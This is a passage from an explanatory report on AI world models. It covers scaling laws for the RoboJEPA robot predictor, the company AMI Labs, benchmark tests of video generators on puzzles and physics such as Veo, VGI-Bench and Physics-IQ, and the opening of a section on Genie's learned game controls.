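| Recognising objects (ImageNet) | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| Spotting physically impossible events (IntPhys 2) | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Labelling each part of a scene (ADE20K, higher is better) | 24.4 | 47.9 |
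| Estimating depth (NYUv2 error, lower is better) | 0.642 | 0.307 |

The encoders are nearly equal at naming what a clip contains, but V-JEPA 2.1 is about twice as good at describing where things are. Zholus and colleagues suspect that a robot's world model needs this spatial detail to scale, more than it needs features associated with physical understanding. The comparison does not prove this, since the encoders also differ in size and training recipe, but it suggests that a scaling trend can depend on a design decision that barely affects scores on the standard benchmarks. A researcher using only the V-JEPA 2 encoder might have concluded that robot world models do not scale.

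### RoboJEPA's data and models

RoboJEPA keeps the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder frozen and enlarges only the predictor. Its training data combine 23 public datasets from 12 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and humanoids. They contain 2.87 million episodes and 15,022 hours of video, of which Zholus and colleagues describe 6,692 hours as having matching actions. Much of the difference is the same movement filmed from another angle, not separate video without actions, because the larger total counts each camera's recording separately and the smaller one measures how long the robots were moving. The robots' combined active time is less than half the time a four-year-old has been awake. Two collections, AgiBot World and Open X-Embodiment, supply about 81% of the hours of action.

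Robots differ in their joints, cameras and controls, so Zholus and colleagues give each of 26 combinations of robot and control scheme its own small input layer, which converts commands into a common format. The rest of the network is shared. They also found that training on several descriptions of the same movement, such as the path of the gripper and the speeds of the joints, improves the model at a given compute budget. This gets more out of scarce recordings, though it does not add new events.

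The eight predictors have 22 million, 50 million, 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their training compute ranges from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP. Training penalises errors in predicting the next frame and in rollouts, where the model continues from its own predictions. These training runs are small next to those of language models. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a language model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need all the usable public text, and the largest predictor run used about one five-hundred-thousandth of that compute.

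### The scaling law and its slope

To fit a law, Zholus and colleagues measured each model's average error over nine-step rollouts, on scenes that they had kept out of training. One set of scenes comes from a real Franka arm in DROID, and the other from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. At each level of compute they kept the lowest error that any model size achieved, and these best results follow

L(C) = A·C^(α − γ ln C) + E

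C is training compute and E is again the floor that more compute does not remove. If γ is zero, this is an ordinary power law. Otherwise the exponent itself changes with compute. Writing R = L − E for the reducible error and taking logarithms gives

ln R = ln A + α ln C − γ (ln C)²

and differentiating with respect to ln C gives the local slope:

d ln R / d ln C = α − 2γ ln C

The slope is the percentage change in the reducible error when compute rises by 1%. For DROID the fitted values are α = 1.91, γ = 0.02308, A = 7.96 × 10⁻¹⁹ and E = 0.218, so the slope is −0.43 at 10²² FLOP and steepens by about 0.11 with every tenfold increase in compute. An ordinary power law fitted to the same models has a constant slope of −0.151 and a lower floor (E = 0.182). The DROID figures below are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded parameters.

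| Training compute (FLOP) | Local slope | Reducible error | Total error | Total error under the ordinary power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | −0.22 | 0.070 | 0.288 | 0.286 |
| 10²¹ | −0.32 | 0.038 | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| 10²² | −0.43 | 0.016 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10²³ | −0.53 | 0.005 | 0.223 | 0.219 |
| 10²⁴ | −0.64 | 0.001 | 0.219 | 0.208 |

Returns diminish even though the slope keeps getting steeper, because the slope applies only to the error that is still reducible. At 10²³ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest run, that is only about 2% of the total. From there, ten times more compute would lower the total by about 0.004, whereas the ordinary law predicts 0.011. The step from 10²¹ to 10²² lowers it by 0.022. The two curves agree almost exactly up to 10²² and diverge beyond it, in the range that matters for deciding whether to pay for a larger run.

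The formula also fails at low compute. Its slope reaches zero at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below that the fitted error rises with compute, which makes no sense. No run was that small, so the fit is unaffected, but the formula evidently summarises a range of results and does not describe a mechanism that holds at every scale.

Zholus and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to 47 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from models of up to 2 billion parameters, then predicting 33 checkpoints from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The predictions were off by an average of 0.0006 on DROID and 0.0014 on RoboCasa. The ordinary power law was off by 0.0020 and 0.0037, and two more elaborate formulas also did worse. A gap of 0.0006 is small even compared with the 0.005 of reducible error that remains, so this is stronger evidence of predictability than V-JEPA 2's successive improvements.

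This evidence is weaker than the evidence for language models, however. Zholus and colleagues chose among four formulas by seeing which one best predicted the large models, so they used those models both to select the law and to test it. The extrapolation is also short. A training step of the 8-billion-parameter model uses less than four times the compute of a step at 2 billion, and the whole set of runs covers fewer than four orders of magnitude, compared with more than seven in some of Kaplan's results for text.

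### Why the error levels off

The floor, E, is specific to the training recipe. Zholus and colleagues lowered it without new data by changing the last phase of training, making the models predict ten steps ahead instead of two and adding higher-resolution images. Each training step in this phase takes about three times as much compute for the 8-billion-parameter model, but beyond roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total, the longer rollouts give lower error for the same compute.

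The limit on data is harder to overcome. Zholus and colleagues write that they trained for several passes over a fixed collection and that their models are close to saturating it. In an appendix they describe the same runs as single-epoch, meaning one pass, but the token counts suggest several. If the largest run consisted entirely of the less compute-intensive kind of step, it made about 300,000 steps of 7.2 million tokens each, or some 2 trillion tokens. The 15,022 hours of video, sampled at four frames a second and 300 tokens a frame, contain about 65 billion. The researchers conclude that further progress will probably need more robot recordings and more varied ones, not just more parameters.

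The law therefore describes what happens when compute grows and the data stay the same. It does not show how the error would respond to ten times as many robot hours, which we would need to know before treating robot data as a new source of scaling. It also does not cover internet video, because the encoder trained on that video never changes.

### Success rates in simulation and on a real arm

Lower prediction error is useful only if it helps robots perform tasks better. Zholus and colleagues tested four tasks in the simulated kitchens and found that success on each begins at a different level of training compute.

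| Task in the simulated kitchen | Compute at which success appears |
|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a target position | about 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Move it while holding an object | about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Reach around an appliance | about 10²¹ FLOP, levelling off near 10²² |
| Push an object towards a target | about 10²² FLOP |

Pushing is hardest because the arm begins and ends in the same place, so the start and goal pictures differ only in where the object is. The planner can succeed only if the model predicts that contact will move the object. No model trained with less than about 10²² FLOP predicted this, and only the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were trained with more.

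The threshold may be less abrupt than it looks. The push task counts any movement of the object towards its target as a success, so a model could have been getting steadily better at predicting contact without producing a working plan. But Zholus and colleagues had to run the test to find that pushing starts to work at 10²² FLOP, because the smooth law would not have predicted it.

The link between prediction error and success also depended on how the models were trained. With two-step rollouts, the results on reaching around an appliance were erratic, and the 300-million-parameter model beat the one with a billion. Training on ten-step rollouts produced a clear trend. So prediction error is a good stand-in for robot performance when training resembles use, but can otherwise mislead. The curves for the simulated tasks also follow the best results at each level of compute, and for three of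 the four tasks the fit excludes results too far below the trend. The curves therefore show what a well-chosen model can achieve, and a typical model should be expected to do worse.

In tests on a real Franka arm, Zholus and colleagues gave each model a single picture of the finished state, without the intermediate pictures that V-JEPA 2-AC had needed. The "lift" task requires the arm to hold the object in the air until the attempt ends, while "pick and place" requires only that the object end up in the right spot.

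| Predictor size | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Grasping and lifting clearly improve with model size, but pick and place hardly does. Zholus and colleagues report 30 attempts per model and task, so the gap between 17% and 27% is three attempts. Some of the figures, such as 2%, cannot come from 30 attempts, so the number of attempts must have varied. Small models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while models with 2 billion parameters or more kept it closed, and the largest could recover after a bad approach.

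π0.5, a robot controller trained to imitate recorded actions, succeeded on 53% of pick-and-place attempts, 5% of grasping attempts and 0% of lifting attempts. The comparison with RoboJEPA is loose because π0.5 received written instructions and extra training on DROID. Still, after a nearly 400-fold increase in parameters, RoboJEPA completes about a quarter of its attempts at the task that matters most in a kitchen or a warehouse. Error can fall predictably while the success rate remains far from useful.

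### AMI Labs

LeCun has started a company, AMI Labs, to pursue this approach. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that the founders had planned in December to raise €500 million. At the time of the deal, the company had no product or research results of its own. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said that AMI Labs could not release a product in three months like a typical start-up because it was starting with fundamental research. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

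AMI Labs promises controllable systems that understand the real world, remember, reason and plan. It intends to work with companies in manufacturing, biomedicine, robotics and other industries that hold a lot of data, and to build a "universal world model" as the basis for a general intelligent system. LeCun has given no date for the first model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who helped build V-JEPA 2 and now runs world models at AMI Labs, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, as summarised in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

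The published evidence for the approach has so far come mostly from outside AMI Labs. Meta and the Montreal institute Mila developed RoboJEPA, and LeCun is not among its authors. In December 2025, he and some of the engineers who later joined AMI Labs published VL-JEPA, a model that combines vision and language. With 1.6 billion parameters, it matched the best 2-billion-parameter models of its kind on visual understanding and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. LeMagIT remarks that matching them is not impressive in itself and that the saving in computation is more interesting.

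Pascale Fung, another co-founder, made the company's case in a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026 (Leiphone, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, 2026). She argued that JEPA models are smaller, faster and less sensitive to noise than models that generate every pixel, and that language models learn about the world secondhand. She also cited several tests on which language models do poorly at physical reasoning. On PhysBench, which has 10,000 multiple-choice questions about objects and scenes, people score 95.9% and the best vision-language model scored under 52%. On DeepPhy, people score 64.7% and the best general model she listed, a version of Claude, scored 41.2%. Some of her comparisons use GPT-4o, which is several generations old, so the gap has probably narrowed. The comparisons show that language models are weak at physical reasoning, but they don't show that JEPA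 models are good at it.

### Tests of general capability

Fung's most direct comparison is IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell a physically possible scene from an impossible one, such as an object passing through a wall. Guessing would score about 50%, and people were nearly perfect. Generative models scored 55.6% or less. V-JEPA 2 did better, at 66.0%. V-JEPA 2.1 scored only 58.8%, even though it is the encoder that allowed robot models to scale, so better robot control did not come with better physical judgement.

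Other tests connect the encoder to a language model, which answers questions about video. Assran and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter language model and obtained the best results for that size, including 84.0% on PerceptionTest and 76.9% on TempCompass, which tests the understanding of time in video. This surprised researchers who had assumed that a video encoder must learn from text and pictures together before a language model can use it. Scores were much lower on tests that demand finer distinctions, such as the 44.5% on MVP, where a model earns credit only for answering both questions in a pair correctly. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) continues this work with training data that emphasise the order of events, and again evaluates its models on questions about video.

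In all these experiments, the language model learned to read questions and reason in words from its earlier training on text, and the JEPA encoder gave it better information about the video. None of the published results shows whether the encoder improves the language model's mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning on problems without video. A simple experiment would be to run the same text-only tests on the language model before and after joining it to the encoder, but there is no sign that anyone has reported one.

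RoboJEPA cannot take such a test because it accepts no text and outputs only a prediction of the encoder's representation of a future scene. Interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover would suit it better, because they require planning but no language. Zholus and colleagues tested the model only on robot tasks.

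## Video generators tested on reasoning and physics

Unlike a JEPA, a video generator draws the future it predicts, including the leaves and reflections that LeCun thinks a model should ignore. Some developers believe that a network can draw them convincingly only if it has learned how the world behaves. OpenAI made this case in February 2024 when it introduced Sora, a model that turned written descriptions into short clips. In its technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators*, OpenAI called such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) quotes this phrase as the claim to be tested. Sora and its rival Kling drew wide attention from universities and companies, according to *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and world models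 for robots.

Sora's lead did not last. OpenAI followed it with Sora 2 in 2025. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared nine generators on visual puzzles, and Sora 2 came fourth, well behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. By then researchers had begun to test OpenAI's larger claim by asking generators to solve puzzles and predict the outcomes of physical experiments.

### From noise to video

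Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, a program takes a real clip, adds random noise to it and has the network identify the noise:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x is the clip, usually in compressed form, ε is the noise, and a sets how much of the original survives. It is close to 1 for a lightly damaged clip and close to 0 for one that is almost pure static. The network's estimate of the noise is ε̂, and training minimises

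‖ ε − ε̂(x_t, t, c) ‖²

where t tells the network how noisy the clip is and c is extra information such as a caption. Suppose one number in the clip is 0.8, the noise drawn for it is −0.5 and a is 0.64. The network receives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. If it guesses that the noise was −0.4, the loss for that number is 0.01 and the implied original is about 0.73. When there is little noise, the network only has to tidy up texture. When the noise hides nearly everything, it has to rely on what videos are usually like, and knowledge of objects and motion becomes useful.

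To make a new video, the generator starts from pure noise, estimates which part of it to remove, removes some of that part and repeats, often for several dozen steps. Most generators refine all the frames together, so the beginning and end of the clip take shape at the same time. The extra information, c, steers the process. During training, c is the clip's caption, its first frame or both, and afterwards the user supplies it.

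A researcher can test a video generator on a maze by supplying a drawing of it as the first frame, with a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal, and asking for a video in which the red circle slides along the white path to the green one. The generator has learned to produce videos that fit a first frame and a caption, and the best fit here is a video in which the circle reaches the goal by a legal route. But the generator has no separate procedure for finding that route, and it can produce a smooth, convincing video of the circle sliding through a wall.

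### Veo and the case for zero-shot reasoning

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested Veo, Google's video generator, on tasks it had not been trained to do, which is what "zero-shot" means. They argue that video models are becoming general-purpose tools for vision, much as language models became general-purpose tools for text. They generated 18,384 videos in all. For 62 tasks, from outlining objects to rolling a burrito, they ran the newer version, Veo 3, twelve times each and judged the videos by eye. They took any success rate above zero as a sign that the model had the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it was reliable.

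They also measured seven tasks more systematically. Four of the results, each counting the best of ten attempts, are:

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% | Veo 2: 14% |
| Lining up every animal in a picture | up to 93% | Veo 2: around chance |
| Separating objects (overlap with the correct outlines, 1 is perfect) | 0.74 | Google's image editor Nano Banana: 0.73 |
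| Detecting edges (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | best specialised model: 0.90 |

Allowing ten attempts makes both versions look more reliable than they are. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 78% chance of at least one success in ten would mean about 14% per attempt, because 1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. The same calculation gives Veo 2 about 1.5%, so the improvement between versions is large whether measured per attempt or over ten. If some mazes were much easier than others, the rates per attempt would be higher. To benefit from repeated attempts, a user would also need a way to pick out the correct video. A short program can do this for mazes, but a video of someone repairing a pump is much harder to check.

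Veo 3 failed in ways that look systematic. In one test it had to complete a picture analogy by applying the same change to a new object. It managed changes of colour and size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. Its scores also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When it had to complete a symmetrical pattern, scores from the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that the measured scores are a lower bound on what the model can do. That is reasonable for a claim about capability, but someone relying on the model would care about its typical score.

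Some of Veo's success may be due to a language model that rewrites each request before Veo receives it. The researchers accept that in some tasks, such as sudoku, the solution probably came from the language model. To check the others, they gave pictures of the mazes, the symmetry puzzles and a robot-navigation task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, by itself, and it could not solve them reliably. When they gave it the mazes as text, it did better than Veo 3 on the small ones but worse on 9×9 grids.

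Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024 and Veo 3 in May 2025. Wiedemer and colleagues treat the improvement between them as evidence of rapid progress, and compare Veo 3 to a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. They do not give either version's size, training data or compute. Without those figures, nobody can attribute this rapid improvement to scale or use it to predict how a model ten times larger would perform.

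### A matched comparison with language models

A fairer way to find out what video pretraining contributes is to train a video model and a language model on the same examples. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) did this with CogVideoX1.5, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B, a language model of similar size. The researchers froze both models and trained only small added sets of weights, called adapters. The language model read and wrote each puzzle as text listing the contents of a grid. For the video model, each example was a clip that showed the puzzle for the first half of its frames and then the solution, and the researchers read the model's answer from the last frame. An answer counted only if every cell was right.

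The hardest test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. With two attempts per puzzle, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8.00%. This is one of the few results in which a model trained on video does better than a language model at abstract reasoning.

The advantage was larger on puzzles for which the researchers could supply more examples. The table shows the share of test puzzles solved after training on 100 and on 500 examples.

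| Task | Video model, 100 | Language model, 100 | Video model, 500 | Language model, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 60% | 1% | 60% | 6% |
| Hitori (removing repeated numbers from a grid) | 92% | 28% | 94% | 64% |
| Connect 4, finding the winning move | 85% | 69% | 89% | 69% |
| Mazes of 21×21 cells | 94% | 0.5% | 100% | 19.5% |
| The same mazes after training on 13×13 ones | 59% | 0% | 88.5% | 6% |
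| Chess, finding checkmate in one move | 8% | 24% | 20% | 44% |

The video model needed far fewer examples than the language model on puzzles that depend on layout. The language model caught up on some tasks, reaching 92.5% on the 21×21 mazes after 5,000 examples, and it did better at chess, probably because the web has many written chess games. On one-dimensional patterns, where each row of black and white cells determines the next, the two models did about equally well. On two-dimensional versions, such as Conway's Game of Life, the video model again learned from fewer examples.

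ConceptARC, a second set of abstract puzzles, groups its tasks by concept. Wan2.1, a video model with 14 billion parameters, solved 83% of the counting tests, compared with 13% for the language model Qwen3-4B. But it solved none of the tests that involve putting things in order, while Qwen3-4B solved 27%. Averaged over all 16 concepts, Wan2.1 scored 41% and the best fine-tuned language model scored 24%. Among the video models, CogVideoX1.5 scored 33% with 5 billion parameters, while LTX scored 24% with 13 billion. Acuaviva and colleagues suspect that LTX compresses its videos so heavily that it loses the structure of the grid.

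The experiment gives both models the same training on the puzzles, but they differ in architecture and in how much computation went into their pretraining. It also has no control that uses the same video architecture without video pretraining. Part of the video model's advantage may therefore come from processing a grid as a picture, with neighbouring cells kept next to each other, and not from anything it learned from video. The researchers also trained the language model to output the finished grid directly, so it could not work through the puzzle in words. Larger models that reason in text have scored higher on ARC-AGI. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 21% of the puzzles in a single attempt, against 12.5% for the video model. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* a verified score of 97.5% for Anthropic's model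 of that name on the same generation of puzzles.

Showing pictures to a language model does not produce the same head start. Acuaviva and colleagues trained a small version of Google's Gemma, which accepts both text and images, on 1,000 sudoku puzzles. It solved none when given the puzzles as pictures. When they trained it on three examples to copy out the grid in a picture, it answered every new picture with one of the three grids it had memorised.

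### Realistic puzzles and stricter marking

Sudoku grids and line-drawn mazes look unlike the videos that generators are trained on, so a generator could fail on them because the drawing style is unfamiliar rather than because it reasons poorly. He et al. therefore built VGI-Bench from photorealistic pictures, with 810 problems of 27 types, including driving a toy car through a wooden maze, folding flat tiles into a solid shape and packing a beach bag with sensible items. They score the whole clip, because a generator can produce a perfect final frame after breaking the rules in earlier ones.

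A language model that can view images gives each video 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much of the task it completes, then counts violations of each rule on a checklist. A rule broken x times scores 1/(x + 1), and the final score is the completion mark multiplied by the average over the checklist. For example, if a car reaches the goal but drives through one wall, and the checklist has five rules, the average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9 and the final score is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. A car that broke the same rule once but only got halfway would score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The automatic marker agreed with human preferences between pairs of videos 73.2% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

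| Category (scores out of 100) | Seedance 2.0 | MiniMax-H3 | Sora 2 | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging and selecting objects | 60.8 | 41.6 | 43.9 | 45.9 |
| Handling objects | 56.0 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 42.5 |
| Events that unfold over time | 45.3 | 40.3 | 34.8 | 22.3 |
| Puzzles with explicit rules | 44.6 | 50.6 | 29.5 | 22.4 |
| Overall | 51.0 | 44.4 | 36.7 | 32.0 |
| Fully solved with no rule broken | 14.0% | 12.1% | 6.2% | 5.3% |

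People solved 97.1%, but they had an easier job because they could draw a route on the picture or explain their answer aloud instead of producing a video. The figures also depend on how He and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if, in a trial, at least one leading generator solved a sampled problem and at least one failed. This makes the benchmark good at ranking current models, but a score of 51 out of 100 doesn't measure how close a model is to human ability.

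Veo 3.1 fully solved 5.3% of these problems, whereas its predecessor solved 78% of small mazes in up to ten attempts. The newer test allowed one attempt, set harder problems and marked the whole process, which would explain most of the gap. Some of the difficulty is in drawing the solution. When the researchers wrote the complete solution into the prompt, scores rose only slightly, and only for some models. Even when given the answer, a video generator has to keep every object in place for several seconds as it carries the answer out, whereas a language model can just repeat it.

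### Training on synthetic puzzles

Video generators might improve by practicing on gradable problems, as language models did, because a program can produce unlimited mazes and sliding-block puzzles. The VBVR project had already fine-tuned three open video models on a million synthetic examples with abstract graphics. Researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions on VGI-Bench and grouped the tasks by how closely their structure resembled the training puzzles.

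| Model (score before → after fine-tuning) | Same structure | Partly shared structure | Different structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 15.3 → 55.8 | 17.8 → 34.9 | 29.2 → 35.4 |
| Wan2.1 | 11.3 → 25.1 | 17.0 → 20.2 | 25.6 → 22.0 |
| LTX-2.3 | 15.0 → 24.1 | 18.2 → 23.6 | 15.5 → 19.2 |

The average gain is 21 points on tasks with the same structure and 2 points on tasks with a different one. All the test pictures look like photographs, so some learning clearly carries over from abstract drawings to realistic pictures, but the ability to solve a new kind of problem hardly does. Wan2.2's scores rose by 34 points on tasks that need planning but fell by 11 on tasks that depend on the order of events. On some tasks, such as untying a knot, the fine-tuned model broke far fewer rules without succeeding noticeably more often.

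This is the most direct evidence so far on whether synthetic video puzzles could become a scalable source of general skill, and it is discouraging. It is also incomplete, because He and colleagues compared each model before and after only one fine-tuning programme and did not vary the range of puzzles. Training on a thousand kinds of puzzle might transfer better than training on a million examples from a limited range.

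The way generators work may be a deeper obstacle. Wiedemer and colleagues call a generated video a "chain of frames", by analogy with the chain of thought in which a language model writes out its reasoning. A language model can write down a wrong step and later correct it. To look for something similar in video, He and colleagues decoded the half-finished videos of four open models at several points in the denoising process. Between the 4th and 10th steps, 23% of the visible solutions changed from one wrong answer to another, and none changed from wrong to right. Corrections did not exceed 1% at any stage. In the second half of the process, 91% of solutions stayed the same while the model sharpened the picture. The generator determines early what will happen in the video and uses most of its computation to improve how it looks, so extra denoising steps are a poor substitute for longer reasoning.

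### Physics-IQ

Puzzles have rules that a prompt can state, so physical laws are a better test of what a generator learned from video, provided the prompt does not give away the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a falling apple, which may fall because the model has learned how things move or because the prompt said it falls.

Motamed and colleagues set out the arguments over whether a model can learn physics just by watching video. Supporters argue that predicting the next frame requires knowing that things fall and that juice colours the water it is poured into, and they point out that language models learned a great deal from predicting the next word. Sceptics reply that a model that only watches can't tell causes from coincidences, and that with enough training data it can produce realistic video by copying common patterns.

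To test video generators on physics, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 experiments involving solids, liquids, heat, light and magnets. They filmed each experiment twice from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos. The generator receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of those three seconds, with a caption that does not reveal the outcome, and must produce the remaining five seconds. The experiments are deliberately unusual. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of falling dominoes, so a model that has merely seen many domino videos will probably show the whole row falling.

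Three of the four measures compare where, when and how much movement occurs, and the fourth compares pixels. The location score is the area where both videos show movement divided by the area where either does. If the real movement covers 100 small squares, the generated movement covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. Two real recordings of the same experiment never match exactly, so Motamed and colleagues scale the results so that a second real take would score 100%. If the two real takes scored 0.8 against each other, the generator's 0.5 would become 0.5/0.8, or about 63%.

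The researchers tested video models including the original Sora, and the best one scored 29.5%. A model's score had no relation to how realistic its videos looked. The models got some experiments right, which the researchers take as a sign that a model may acquire certain physical principles from observation alone.

Developers of newer generators soon adopted Physics-IQ as a standard test and began using it to guide their work. But in *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the 198 videos that models have to continue had unclear or wrong prompts, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One caption described a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform when the platform was still. They also objected that the original score divides one average by another, which gives extra weight to experiments whose two real takes match closely, and they replaced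 it with a separate score for each video.

These corrections considerably changed the ranking of six recent generators, including Sora 2. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.46, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order, so about four of the 15 pairs of models swapped places. Positions on a Physics-IQ leaderboard therefore depend partly on scoring choices and prompts, and a rise of a few points from one release to the next is weak evidence of better physics. The early models, however, scored far too far below 100% for mislabelled captions to explain the gap.

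### Why good prediction need not mean a general law

The effect of scale is hard to study with real footage because nobody knows exactly what the models have already seen. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How far is video generation from world model* by generating all the training video with a simulator. The clips showed simple coloured shapes moving at constant speed, colliding or flying in an arc, exactly as classical mechanics predicts. The researchers trained diffusion models on these clips, gave the models the opening frames of new clips, and compared the predicted movement with the simulator's.

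The models predicted almost perfectly when speeds and sizes were within the range seen in training. They made mistakes on new combinations of familiar objects and events, but fewer as the training data became more varied. They failed outside the training range, and neither larger models nor more data solved the problem. Kang and colleagues concluded that video generators would not learn fundamental physical laws through scaling alone.

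The models instead tended to copy the training example most similar to the new case, with colour mattering most, then size, speed and shape. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a square.

Training loss does not show whether a model has learned a physical law or is copying its training examples. A ball at constant speed obeys x = x₀ + vt. Suppose a model trained on speeds from 1 to 4 metres a second has learned, in effect, to find the closest known speed and replay it. With enough examples, its error in that range is almost zero. Given a ball moving at 6 metres a second, it replays one moving at 4, and after two seconds the ball is 4 metres out of place. A model that had learned the equation would be right at every speed. More clips in the same range make the copying more accurate but do not push the model to learn the equation.

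Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *What has a foundation model found?*, which used sequences of planetary positions instead of video. They trained a network to predict orbits in simulated solar systems, which it did well, and then adapted it to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two bodies' masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned this law should have picked up the new task easily, but theirs did not. The formula the researchers fitted to its predicted forces made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

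The history of astronomy makes the result less surprising. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately without any notion of gravitational force, decades before Newton explained them. Similarly, training a network only to predict positions does not require it to learn the forces that produce them. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which guarantees that a capable agent has learned what its actions lead to, but not that it has found the simplest law behind them.

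### The reply that scale and better data may close the gap

Those who expect generators to learn physics can point to Kang and colleagues' finding that performance on new combinations improves with more varied training data. A model may therefore not need Newton's laws to be useful. Most events in a kitchen or a warehouse are new arrangements of familiar objects at familiar speeds, and training on enough of the world's video could cover nearly all of them. Wiedemer and colleagues compare video generators to GPT-3, which did worse than specialised systems on many tasks before later models overtook those systems. They found no sign that success was levelling off as they allowed more attempts per task, and they expect training with automatic checkers to raise scores further. Motamed and colleagues also expected rapid advances, although the models they tested scored low.

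Better data may matter more than more data. Because generators copy the nearest case in their training data, developers could add footage of very fast, very heavy or oddly coloured objects, which simulators can produce in unlimited quantities. This remedy has limits, since the VBVR models improved mostly on puzzles structured like the ones they trained on. Developers would have to anticipate each gap, whereas much of the appeal of text was that they did not have to list in advance what a model should learn.

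Commercial models can't show whether scaling teaches video generators physics that holds outside their training data, because successive versions differ in size, data and training method at once. Answering that would require training generators of several sizes on the same real video, then testing them on speeds, weights or arrangements that lie a known amount outside the training range. If their errors on those tests fell smoothly as the models grew, that would be a scaling law for physics. Kang and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment on simulated shapes and found no such trend.

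The sceptics' objection about cause and effect would remain even then. Some developers have responded by building generators that take a user's actions as input while the video is running.

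## Generated worlds as training grounds for agents: Genie, SIMA and Dreamer

An AI agent that could act inside a generated video and see the results would be learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, without the risk of breaking a robot. The generator could keep supplying new scenes for as long as someone paid for the computing. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) suggested that their model might hold "the key to unlocking unlimited data" for training general agents. Google DeepMind has since built three more versions of Genie.

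### How the first Genie learned its controls

A generator can respond to actions only if it has learned what they do. Online video rarely records which buttons a player pressed, so Bruce and colleagues had their model infer the actions. They collected about 244,000 hours of public video of two-dimensional platform games and kept 30,000 after filtering.

Genie has three parts. A video tokenizer compresses each small frame into about 920 tokens, each one of 1,024 possible codes. A latent action model compares successive frames and infers an action for each step:

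a(t) = E(x(1), …, x(t+1))

x̂(t+1) = D(x(1), …, x(t), a(1), …, a(t))

Here x(t) is frame t. The encoder, E, receives the next frame as well as the earlier ones and must summarise the change as one of only eight codes, a(t). The decoder, D, must reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and the codes alone. The earlier frames already show the scenery, so a code is most useful if it conveys what they don't determine, such as whether the character jumped or kept walking. A code holds three bits, whereas the tokens of one frame hold about 9,200, so a code is too small to hold the whole frame.

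The remaining part, a dynamics model with 10.1 billion parameters, predicts the tokens of the next frame from the earlier frames and the codes. After training, Bruce and colleagues discarded the encoder and decoder and let the player choose the codes. The player supplies a picture, picks a code from 0 to 7, gets the next frame and picks again. Nobody assigned meanings to the codes, so a player has to discover what each one does, but its effect stays the same from scene to scene.

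Bruce and colleagues trained dynamics models with 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and each larger model reached a lower training loss. The final run processed 942 billion tokens, roughly one pass over the filtered video. These results show how well a model predicts game footage but do not measure how much an agent could learn inside the model.

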